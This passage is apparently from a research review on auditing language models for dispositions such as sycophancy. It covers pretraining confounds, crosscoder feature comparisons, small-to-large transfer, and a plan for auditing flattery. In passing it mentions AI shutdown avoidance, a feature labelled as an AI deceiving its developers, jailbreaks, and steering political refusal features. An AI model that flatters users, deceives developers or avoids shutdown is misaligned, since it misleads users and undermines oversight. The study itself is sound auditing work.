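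Some of Talkie's other answers could also be mistaken for an outlook on life. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie calls a second world war unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels. Talkie was trained almost entirely on text from before that war, so it had little basis for predicting it, though an auditor might score the answer as optimism. To check for optimism, the auditor could supply the missing history in the prompt and then ask how likely a further war is.

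Such explanations can teach a model only a limited amount. Levine and colleagues showed several examples of Python code to models trained on old text. The models could then write some new programs, but all the correct ones were single lines or small changes to the examples. Likewise, a paragraph about AI shutdown might teach talkie the word "shutdown" but not much about why an AI would avoid being shut down.

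### Why the released pair can't yet settle a question about assistants

To turn talkie into an assistant, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on questions and answers made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then used preference optimization, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging talkie's answers. During this stage, Sonnet's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

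The researchers acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this training, a smaller version responded in "listicles", the numbered lists common on the web. If the finished talkie flatters its users, the habit could have come from its pretraining corpus, from the etiquette manuals or from Claude's preferences. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own models trained on old text as judges.

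talkie-lm's model page, *talkie 13b*, offers the modern twin only as a base model, so comparing it with the talkie assistant would mix the difference in pretraining with the effects of post-training. Researchers can instead compare the two base models or post-train the twin themselves. Using the same procedure would still produce different training data, because the judge would rate the twin's own answers. Training both models on a fixed set of examples would make their post-training more similar. A modern judge might also push both assistants toward the same manner, hiding some of the difference between them.

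Nobody seems to have published a comparison of dispositions in talkie and its twin. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) comes closest, with an experiment in which people question a model and then predict its moral verdicts. From about 420 candidates, the researchers chose 12 questions that would have made sense before 1930, asked for a moral judgement instead of a fact, and still mattered today. These are good criteria for keeping a model's ignorance from affecting its answers. But the experiment measures how well people predict a model, and it scores them against one reference answer per question, so it doesn't show how often talkie would give each verdict.

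*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, shows that talkie's performance depends heavily on the test format. The fine-tuned version seemed to struggle with the complexity of fill-in-the-blank questions, but it did better than other open-weight models and even GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical context. An auditor who used only fill-in-the-blank questions would therefore underrate it.

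### Which confounds are fatal?

Some confounds only blur a comparison, mostly by adding noise or shifting the result a little. Others are fatal because they could produce the whole difference in a consistent direction, and training more models on the same two corpora wouldn't fix that. The last column shows which kind each confound usually is, but a blurring confound can become fatal if it is large enough.

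| Confound | Likely push | Control | If uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes other topics | Either way, depending on the topics lost | Remove similar text that doesn't mention the target | Uninterpretable |
| Repeated documents | Toward what the remaining text teaches | Sham filter that removes documents at random | Blurs |
| Changed data order | Either way | Replace documents in place; train several models per corpus | Blurs |
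| Baseline from another project | Either way | Retrain the baseline with the other models | Blurs |
| Different general ability | Toward chance on fixed options; toward apparent safety on hard tasks | Harmless tasks of equal difficulty; checkpoints of equal ability | Uninterpretable if the gap is large |
| Different tokenisers | Either way | Shared tokeniser; equal training steps | Blurs |
| Unfamiliar test format | Toward chance | Same practice for both models; several formats | Blurs |
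| Training text resembles the test | Toward the answer in the text | New questions and different kinds of test | Uninterpretable as evidence of a broad disposition |
| Ignorance of the subject | Toward chance or a superficial cue | Comprehension checks; restored factual text | Uninterpretable |
| Scanning errors | Toward lower ability | Similar errors in both corpora | Blurs |
| Leaked text | Toward no difference | Search for leaks; test for knowledge the model shouldn't have | Blurs |
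| Modern judge for both models | Toward the judge's preferences | Compare base models; use fixed post-training data | Blurs |
| Only one model post-trained | Toward the effect of post-training | Post-train both models | Uninterpretable |

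## Can the internal features of separately pretrained models be compared?

A model's answers may not show whether it lacks a concept or understands it but responds differently from another model. Comparing the models' internal features could help, but researchers first need a way to match the features of one model with those of the other.

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Because fine-tuning changes the weights little, most directions still represent the same concepts afterward. Researchers can therefore run a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same sentence and subtract one activation vector from the other. The difference is mostly the effect of fine-tuning.

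Subtracting one model's activations from another's fails as a comparison when the two models start from different random weights. Suppose each model's activation vector has only two numbers, and both models represent flattery equally strongly, one as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). Subtracting gives (1, −1), a large difference even though the models treat flattery identically. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research that instead tests whether two models' representations match after a rotation, a reordering or some other linear transformation. The representations often match in part. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found partly compatible representations even in models trained separately on different languages.

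Late branches are easier to compare than variants trained from scratch. The same review describes experiments in which researchers split a training run in two and trained the copies with different random noise. Copies split early could settle into quite different solutions, but copies split later usually stayed close enough that averaging their weights would still give a working model. Subtraction may therefore work for a late branch, but it probably won't for a variant trained from scratch, even one with the same initial weights.

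### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder gets around the problem by learning a separate direction for each feature in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs as follows.

1. Run both models on the same text and record pairs of activation vectors from a middle layer. If the tokenisers differ, pair the vectors at points where both models have read the same words. When one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads "198" and then "9", the vector for "1989" goes with the vector for "9".
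2. Convert each vector into a score for every feature in the dictionary, using a separate encoder for each model, and average the two models' scores.
3. Keep only the highest scores, about 200 out of 131,072 for each pair, and set the rest to zero.
4. Reconstruct each model's activations with its own decoder, which holds one vector per feature. Multiply each vector by the feature's score and add up the results.
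5. Adjust the encoders and decoders to reduce the reconstruction error in both models, and repeat for 100 million pairs.

If *fᵢ* is the score of feature *i* and *dᵢ*(A) is its vector in model A, then

Reconstruction of A = constant + Σ *fᵢ* × *dᵢ*(A)

The crosscoder reconstructs model B's activations from the same scores, using B's own vectors. In the two-number example, a single flattery feature could have the vector (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other, and the crosscoder would still correctly treat it as shared.

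The lengths of the two vectors indicate how much each model uses a feature. Researchers summarise them as

Relative decoder norm = length of *dᵢ*(A) / [length of *dᵢ*(A) + length of *dᵢ*(B)]

If both vectors have length 2, the result is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If the lengths are 1.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.95 and the feature belongs almost entirely to model A. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count features above 0.95 or below 0.05 as exclusive to one model.

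The angle between a shared feature's two vectors is also informative when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because a feature that points in a new direction may have a new use. The angle is uninformative for separately initialised models. For example, the flattery vectors above are at right angles even though the models don't differ.

### Why a feature can look exclusive when it isn't

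A vector of length zero doesn't prove that a model lacks the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. In their first crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to be exclusive to the chat model, but a closer check didn't confirm this for most of them.

The errors came from how that crosscoder limited the number of active features. Instead of keeping a fixed number of high scores, it used what is called an L1 penalty, which charges every active feature a cost:

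Cost = score × (length of base vector + length of chat vector)

If the base model uses a feature only weakly, training can lower the loss by shrinking the base vector to zero. Minder and colleagues call this error complete shrinkage. In another error, latent decoupling, both models contain a concept, but the crosscoder represents it with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model.

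To detect these errors, they took the vector of a supposedly chat-only feature and calculated what multiple of it best explained the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model, then divided the base model's multiple by the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 for a feature exclusive to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models use equally. A crosscoder that kept only the highest scores, as in step 3 above, made far fewer errors by this test.

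Its exclusive features also accounted for more of the chat model's behaviour. The researchers took the 3,176 features with the most chat-specific norms, added either the top or the bottom half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. At the start of an answer, the top half closed 50 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the bottom half closed 6 percent. Over whole answers, though, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much of the behavioural difference as its features did, so the dictionary can miss important differences.

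Both checks apply one model's vectors directly to the other model's activations, so using them on separately initialised models would require some form of translation between the models.

Crosscoders also miss features that really are exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models, so it lowers the total error about twice as much as an exclusive one. When space in the dictionary is limited, the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it is active very often, and such features tend to respond to several unrelated things. In their comparison of a base model and its fine-tuned version, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

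This bias toward shared features is worst when the models differ only slightly. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found that existing crosscoders failed to isolate the changes made by narrow fine-tuning. They trained a crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations as well as the activations themselves. This isolated features that drove the trained behaviour in ten test models. Because the method subtracts one model's activations from the other's, it might suit a variant that branched off late in pretraining but not one trained from scratch.

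### Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In the main version, 5 percent of the features can describe only model A, 5 percent can describe only model B, and the rest are shared. A reserved feature has no vector in the other model, so training can't turn it into a shared one.

They tested the design on artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model. They applied a random transformation to all of model B's concept vectors to imitate a different architecture. The dedicated design found more of the exclusive concepts than two other crosscoders did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts assigned to one model,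 while others matched no concept.

The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. It is less attractive for studying what a model learned from a corpus, since each false positive that survives later checks becomes a false claim about the corpus.

They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's reserved features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for topics such as the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. To test what the features do, the researchers used steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's vector to the model's activations while it writes. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda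 when the researchers strengthened the party feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it.

The researchers also checked that the features were exclusive without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature's vector, and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how much the effects differed, and all these political features got the highest rating. This result shows only that Qwen has a direction for supporting the party's positions that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still contain information about those positions.

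Most of the reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening. Which features the method found also depended partly on chance. Across five crosscoders with different seeds or different numbers of reserved features, the party feature appeared in all five, the American one in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three.

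The comparison also doesn't show where any of these features came from, and the researchers don't claim it does. Llama and Qwen differ in pretraining data, architecture, tokeniser and post-training. Qwen could have acquired the party feature from Chinese web text or from fine-tuning examples about sensitive questions. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by post-training Qwen's base model, has a similar feature. This is consistent with the feature coming from the shared pretraining, but two Chinese companies could also have post-trained their models to give similar answers.

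Using more reference models doesn't settle the question either. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary on four models (Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2) and measured how much of a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, it could explain. The unexplained part included features about emergency powers, media suspensions and public order. Suppressing these lowered Qwen's refusal rate on a chosen set of political prompts from 100 to 64 percent. Wu and Che stress that such findings depend on which reference models are used, and that anything all of those models share will look normal.

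Their figures also show why a comparison like this needs a baseline. The dictionary left 53 percent of Qwen's activity unexplained when Qwen was in the panel and 73 percent when it wasn't. Mistral's share rose more, from 35 to 59 percent, so by this measure Qwen was no more unusual than Mistral. Qwen did stand out in prediction error, which increased about four times as much as Mistral's when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced each model's activations.

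### Do two dictionaries of the same model agree?

It would be simpler to train a separate dictionary on each model with a sparse autoencoder and match the features, but two dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds can differ greatly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 percent of features were shared between seeds in a large dictionary for Llama 3 8B. At that rate, about 92,000 of the 131,000 features would look exclusive to one copy if the model were compared with itself.

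Other estimates vary widely. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries of three sizes, and *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counted only features with a unique match.

| Source | Features in the dictionary | Features that match across seeds |
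|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | about 75% on average |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| | 4,096 | 87% |
| | 32,768 | 55% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | 8 times the length of the activation vector | 1 to 4% |

The models and matching rules differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But within *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, agreement clearly fell as the dictionary grew, and auditors tend to use large dictionaries to catch rare features.

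The disagreement may matter less than it appears to from these figures. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features reappeared in almost every dictionary, and that these contributed most to reconstructing the model's activations and preserving its predictions. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. As a group, they still covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so the dictionaries may have divided that region differently. An auditor could therefore train several dictionaries and ignore any feature that doesn't recur.

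Training one dictionary on all the models at once avoids having to match features between separate dictionaries. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four separately trained models with about a billion parameters each, including an OLMo 2 model. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much of the variation in activations as four separate dictionaries did. A feature's activity was also 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as when the researchers matched separate dictionaries afterwards. But the training method favors features that the models share, so it is better for describing the models in common terms than for finding features that only one model has.

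A feature's label is weak evidence that the feature is real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries with parts frozen at random values scored comparably to fully trained ones on interpretability. If a feature found in only one variant is labeled "AI deceives its developers", an auditor still has to show, by steering or another intervention, that the feature affects the model's behavior.

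### A comparison that would isolate the corpus

To find out which features come from the pretraining text, researchers could apply a crosscoder to models that differ only in their corpus. They would also need two seed replicates trained on the same corpus, because some features will look exclusive even when the text is identical. Let P₁ and P₂ be the replicates and P′₁ a variant trained on the changed corpus, all with the same post-training. If N counts the exclusive features that pass a fixed set of tests, then

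Excess due to the corpus = N(P₁, P′₁) − N(P₁, P₂)

Suppose the crosscoder finds 400 features exclusive to one model when comparing the original with the variant, and 340 when comparing the two replicates. The changed text then accounts for only about 60 of the 400. With a dedicated-feature crosscoder, the researchers set the number of reserved features in advance, so N has to count only the ones that pass tests such as steering. Several pairs of replicates would be better than one, since the baseline will vary from pair to pair.

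This subtraction counts the 60 features but doesn't identify them. To identify them, researchers could train a second variant, P′₂, and use a crosscoder with four decoders. A feature due to the corpus should have long decoder vectors in P₁ and P₂ and very short ones in P′₁ and P′₂. Some features may fit this pattern by chance. If all four models have different seeds, researchers can estimate how many by counting the features that split the models into other pairs. For example, features that appear in P₁ and P′₁ but not in P₂ and P′₂ can't be due to the corpus.

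The researchers would have to include some of the removed text in the crosscoder's training data, or the crosscoder might never learn the relevant features. A feature missing from one model may reflect only missing knowledge, so a feature is better evidence of a disposition if steering with it changes the model's choices in situations that both models understand.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on different text about AI are obvious candidates, but there is only one run per corpus, so they can't show how much features differ by chance between runs on the same corpus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions another set of three models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers filtered different amounts of text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The nearest published work may be *Crosscoding Through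 Time* (2025), which applies crosscoders to successive checkpoints of a pretraining run to see when linguistic features emerge. Those checkpoints share a corpus and differ in how much of it the model has been trained on.

Researchers could run a small pilot without pretraining any new models. They could compare the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias replicates with one another, and then with the Pythia model of that size trained on data with near-duplicates removed. Removing near-duplicates is unlikely to change a disposition much, but the pilot would show how many features a crosscoder labels as exclusive to one model when only the seed differs. Researchers need that baseline before they interpret any larger comparison.

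### Would a plain summary do as well?

Kempf and colleagues tested whether finding differences between models requires internal features. They compared their language-model summaries with a method based on a sparse autoencoder. That method passes both models' answers through a third model and checks which of the third model's features are active more often for one set of answers than for the other. Because the same model processes all the text, the two audited models' internal directions don't need to match.

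The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, and the differences they found were about equally common and interesting. The summaries were easier to use because they described behaviour more abstractly. For example, when a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the summary described the change as using tables to organise information, while the other method listed more "pipe" and "hyphen" characters. Only the summaries showed that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

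This test did not include crosscoders, which examine the audited models' own activations, but its results set a standard that crosscoders should meet because they take much more work. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three GPUs to collect activations, a day on one GPU to train each crosscoder, and about 500,000 queries to Claude to label and check the features. Kempf and colleagues generated their summaries from answers to 1,000 prompts. Researchers could easily run the same procedure on two seed replicates and count how many differences it produces by chance.

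Summaries can't reveal a difference that never appears in the models' answers, such as the hidden assumption about users' gender. An auditor with access to the weights could start with summaries and save the crosscoder for dispositions that ordinary prompts may not bring out.

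## What can be learned about a model whose pretraining cannot be repeated?

An outside auditor of a commercial model usually can't run any of the experiments described so far. The developer keeps the corpus and intermediate checkpoints private and offers no variant to compare the model with. Often the auditor doesn't have the weights either and can only send prompts and read the answers. The auditor can still experiment on open models and argue that the results carry over, ask the developer to train a late branch, or compare the model with other developers' models.

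### Do results from small models carry over to large ones?

Developers face a similar problem when they choose a corpus. They can't afford to train a large model on every candidate, so they train small ones and pick the corpus that produces the best one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this method picks the better corpus. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model.

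Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right corpus in about 80 percent of the 300 pairs. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size, and a 150-million-parameter run needs about 2 percent of the compute of a full-sized one. Extrapolating a trend from several small sizes was no more accurate for the same compute.

"Better" here means higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues also tested code and mathematics, but not dispositions. Predictability varied a lot even among benchmarks. Very small models could rank corpora on easy science questions, but SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, was hard to predict at any size. Rankings carried over best when scores differed widely between corpora or varied little between seeds. Rankings on dispositions may therefore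 be less reliable, since gender-bias scores varied widely between seeds in both BERT and Pythia.

A model's probabilities can be more informative than its answers. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models on ten corpora and compared their prediction errors. Models with 57 million parameters responded to a change of corpus much as models with 760 million did, using 1/175 of the compute. On two tests, this held even for small models that answered no better than chance. With 1/370 of the compute, the match was poor on two of the six test sets. An auditor's small model may therefore be too weak to answer a question about flattery, but its probabilities may still show whether a corpus makes flattery more or less likely.

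Newer results are mixed. In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), formulas fitted to models with a million parameters correctly ranked about 93 percent of pairs of data mixtures at a billion parameters. But *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that a 35-million-parameter model did better with 36 passes through Wikipedia-derived text than with 24, while an 80-million-parameter model did better with 24.

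Training settings can also reverse a ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ranked 23 corpora using a 125-million-parameter model, then using a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they tuned for each corpus. The two rankings disagreed badly when the small model was trained at a commonly used learning rate, but their correlation was above 0.95 when it was trained at a rate at least 30 times lower. Each corpus has its own best learning rate, and raising the rate slightly reversed the order of two versions of the same corpus. A comparison of models with different pretraining data could have the same problem if it is made at only one learning rate, so researchers should repeat it at a second.

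All of these studies measured benchmark accuracy or prediction error. The best evidence about dispositions comes from Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person reflections, written to fit a constitution of values, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Then they gave the models moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The reflections lowered the rate of risky choices by about 2 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and by 18 percentage points in a model with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

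A researcher who had tested only the smaller model would have concluded that the reflections hardly mattered. In OpenAI's test of text about AI, by contrast, the effects were weaker in the larger model. In both comparisons, the models differed in more than size, and each model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* came from a single run. Researchers do not yet have a reliable rule for predicting a large model's dispositions from those of a small one.

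Sycophancy may also depend on model size. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which Google's PaLM base models showed sycophancy at 62 billion parameters and above, and showed more of it as size increased. A stand-in with a billion parameters might never show the tendency the auditor wants to explain.

A result from a small model may hold on average in a larger one without holding in the same individual cases. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained models to infer causes in small artificial worlds and found that one kind of training data made them reverse the direction of causation more often. The effect appeared at both 25 million and 1 billion parameters. But of the 17 worlds that the small model reversed, the large one reversed only 6, about as many as expected by chance.

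Huang and Cai found something similar in models that share a base model but have different post-training. A late checkpoint from Tülu 3 8B's post-training largely predicts which questions the finished model gives in to pressure on. But predictions from a model post-trained by another route from the same base removed only 19 percent of the error left after accounting for answers without pressure. Stand-ins can therefore help explain why a commercial model flatters people, but an auditor has to test the model itself to find out where it does so.

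### What would a late branch cost, and what would it miss?

A late branch avoids the problem of scale because it uses the audited model itself, but usually only the developer has the checkpoints and data to make one. Tice and colleagues report that each of their 6.9-billion-parameter base models took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. The other figures in this table are estimates that assume the same number of GPU-hours per token.

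| Variant of a 6.9-billion-parameter model | Tokens to train on | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 550 billion | 20,000 |
| Branch at the start of midtraining | 50 billion | about 1,800 |
| Branch after midtraining | 1 billion | about 36 |

The shortest branch takes less time than the supervised fine-tuning that follows it, which used about 4 billion tokens. The whole *DataDecide* suite of 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours, the same as 41 of these full runs.

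Pretraining a hypothetical commercial model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 400 times the compute of one of these runs, or 8 million H100 hours. Redoing the last 1 percent of pretraining would take about 80,000 H100 hours. A developer could do that for one important question, but probably not for every disposition that an auditor asks about.

A late branch can miss what a model learned early. Minder and colleagues tested this by training one model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only at the end. In the larger pair, the model trained on them throughout made the risky choice 19 points less often. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the late model ranked learning and creativity highest, as untreated models did. However, the late model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get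 around a model's refusals) at least as well.

A developer who tried only the late version would have concluded that the reflections help against jailbreaks but don't affect values. The early version's advantage on the dilemmas, however, depended on post-training with answers written in the same persona. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit of their aligned text from late branches, so how much of the effect a late branch reveals depends on the text and the test.

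A disposition to flatter may form early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the internal directions associated with traits such as sycophancy. These directions kept changing throughout pretraining, but most of the change came early, before a late branch would begin.

When a developer releases a base model's weights, outsiders can continue its training on text of their choice. They can then learn how additional flattering text changes the model, but not what the model would have been like without the flattering text it has already learned from.

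### Why models from different developers can share a disposition

An auditor can compare a commercial model with its competitors without training any models. If one assistant flatters users far more than the others, the cause is probably something particular to its developer. If they all flatter users equally, the auditor learns nothing about the cause.

Developers' corpora overlap because much of their text comes from the same web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 67 percent of the training mixture for Meta's first Llama model, and C4, a filtered version of it, supplied another 15 percent. Many of the 25 corpora in *DataDecide* are also filtered from Common Crawl. If models learn to flatter from ordinary web text, they might learn it about equally well from all of those corpora, and comparing them would show little.

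Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each dataset in three open training recipes activated an internal direction associated with agreeing with the user. In all three, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. Frontier models that had already been through preference training generated a sizable part of that fine-tuning data. Many open assistants could therefore pick up flattery from the same commercial one, and an auditor who compared them would wrongly conclude that the habit is universal.

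The age of a corpus can help separate these explanations. PaLM dates from early 2022, before ChatGPT, so its sycophancy can't have come from ChatGPT's answers. The same is true of anything found in the Pythia base models, which were trained on the Pile, a corpus EleutherAI assembled in 2020. But the older evidence conflicts. A 2023 test of OpenAI's base models, which Yao and colleagues also cite, found little or no sycophancy.

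### What developers disclose about pretraining

Auditors could make better use of such comparisons if they knew how the corpora differed. In *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026), Islam and Zaman scored the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining, taken from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score was 8.9. The 27 releases that offered little beyond weights scored between 1 and 10, and the 14 that also offered substantial access to code and data scored between 14 and 18.

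Newer releases were often less informative than older ones. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. A release can also keep the same score while omitting information that the previous one gave. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 met three additional criteria and no longer met three others, including the one about which other models it derives from.

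| Criterion | Weights only (of 27) | Code and data too (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Where to obtain the data again | 0 | 14 |
| Share of each domain, such as news or social media | 0 | 3 |
| Which other models the model derives from | 8 | 9 |
| A named outside party with direct access to the data | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and every reported test | 0 | 0 |

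The criteria are strict, and a release can score zero and still provide useful information. Anyone can download Olmo 3's corpus, for example, but its documentation names no independent party with access. Islam and Zaman had ChatGPT score the releases first, then checked every score themselves. They chose the releases rather than sampling them at random, and included no models available only through a company's own service, the models auditors know least about.

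The most useful disclosures for comparing models from different developers would be the share of each kind of text in the pretraining data, the dates the text covers, and which models wrote any synthetic text. Developers should also disclose which models wrote any synthetic post-training data, which the study left out. A developer that won't publish its corpus could let a named auditor search it, or publish the results of the small-model experiments it used to choose the data. Releasing the base model would let auditors apply their own post-training.

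### A plan for auditing flattery

Suppose a commercial assistant praises weak business plans, and an auditor wants to know whether pretraining caused this. A full audit could go as follows.

1. **Fix the test.** Collect plans that experienced investors consider weak. Present each one twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and define

   Flattery score = rate of praise for the user's plans − rate of praise for the stranger's

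Subtracting this baseline removes general enthusiasm. The baseline matters because models change their answers even without pressure. Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3 7B, at the end of its first pretraining stage, abandoned a planted verdict 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark. The test covers only praise because giving in to objections may have a different origin.

2. **Survey existing models.** Test assistants from several developers, their base models where available, and Pythia. This shows how common the habit is and whether it predates chatbots.

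3. **Use the pretraining that others have paid for.** Give the 75 *DataDecide* models with a billion parameters (25 corpora, three seeds each) the same post-training, and check whether flattery varies more between corpora than between seeds. One corpus comes both with and without posts from Reddit, a forum where people often ask for advice.

4. **Train variants.** Pretrain ten of the smallest Olmicro models on a corpus in which a language model has rewritten flattering replies as plain assessments. Pretrain ten more on a corpus in which the same model has only paraphrased them. This would take about 20 days on one machine with eight GPUs. Repeat the comparison at the largest size the budget allows.

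5. **Post-train every model in two ways.** Use an ordinary public recipe for one set of copies and conversations written entirely by people for the other, because text from commercial assistants may bring their flattery with it.

6. **Check the comparison.** Before post-training, models trained on the plain replies should give flattering replies a lower probability. If they don't, the edit was too weak to test anything. The controls for ability, comprehension and test format apply here as in any pretraining contrast.

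7. **Go back to the developer.** Ask for a late branch of the commercial model with the same edit, and for a search of its corpus for similar dialogues.

The results would support a pretraining origin if the gap between the two sets of variants is larger than the variation between seeds, appears after both kinds of post-training, and doesn't shrink in larger models. If the gap appears after only one kind of post-training, the habit depends on both pretraining and post-training.

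A small gap with a narrow margin of error would count against a pretraining origin if flattery also changed a lot when the post-training data changed. Suppose the models trained on paraphrased flattery score 24 points on average, those trained on plain replies score 23, and the standard deviation between seeds is 5. With ten models per corpus, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is about −4 to 6 points. The edited replies would then account for at most a quarter of the flattery in these models.

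That alone would rule out only the replies that the auditor edited as the source of the flattery, because models could also learn to flatter from product reviews or letters to customers. The case against pretraining as the source would be stronger if flattery also varied no more between the *DataDecide* corpora than between seeds, although a habit learned from web text common to all the corpora would give the same result. The gap would also have to stay small in larger models, since the effect of the reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* was barely visible in the smaller model. If the developer's late branch showed no gap either, that would also be evidence that the flattery didn't come from the last text in the commercial model's pretraining.
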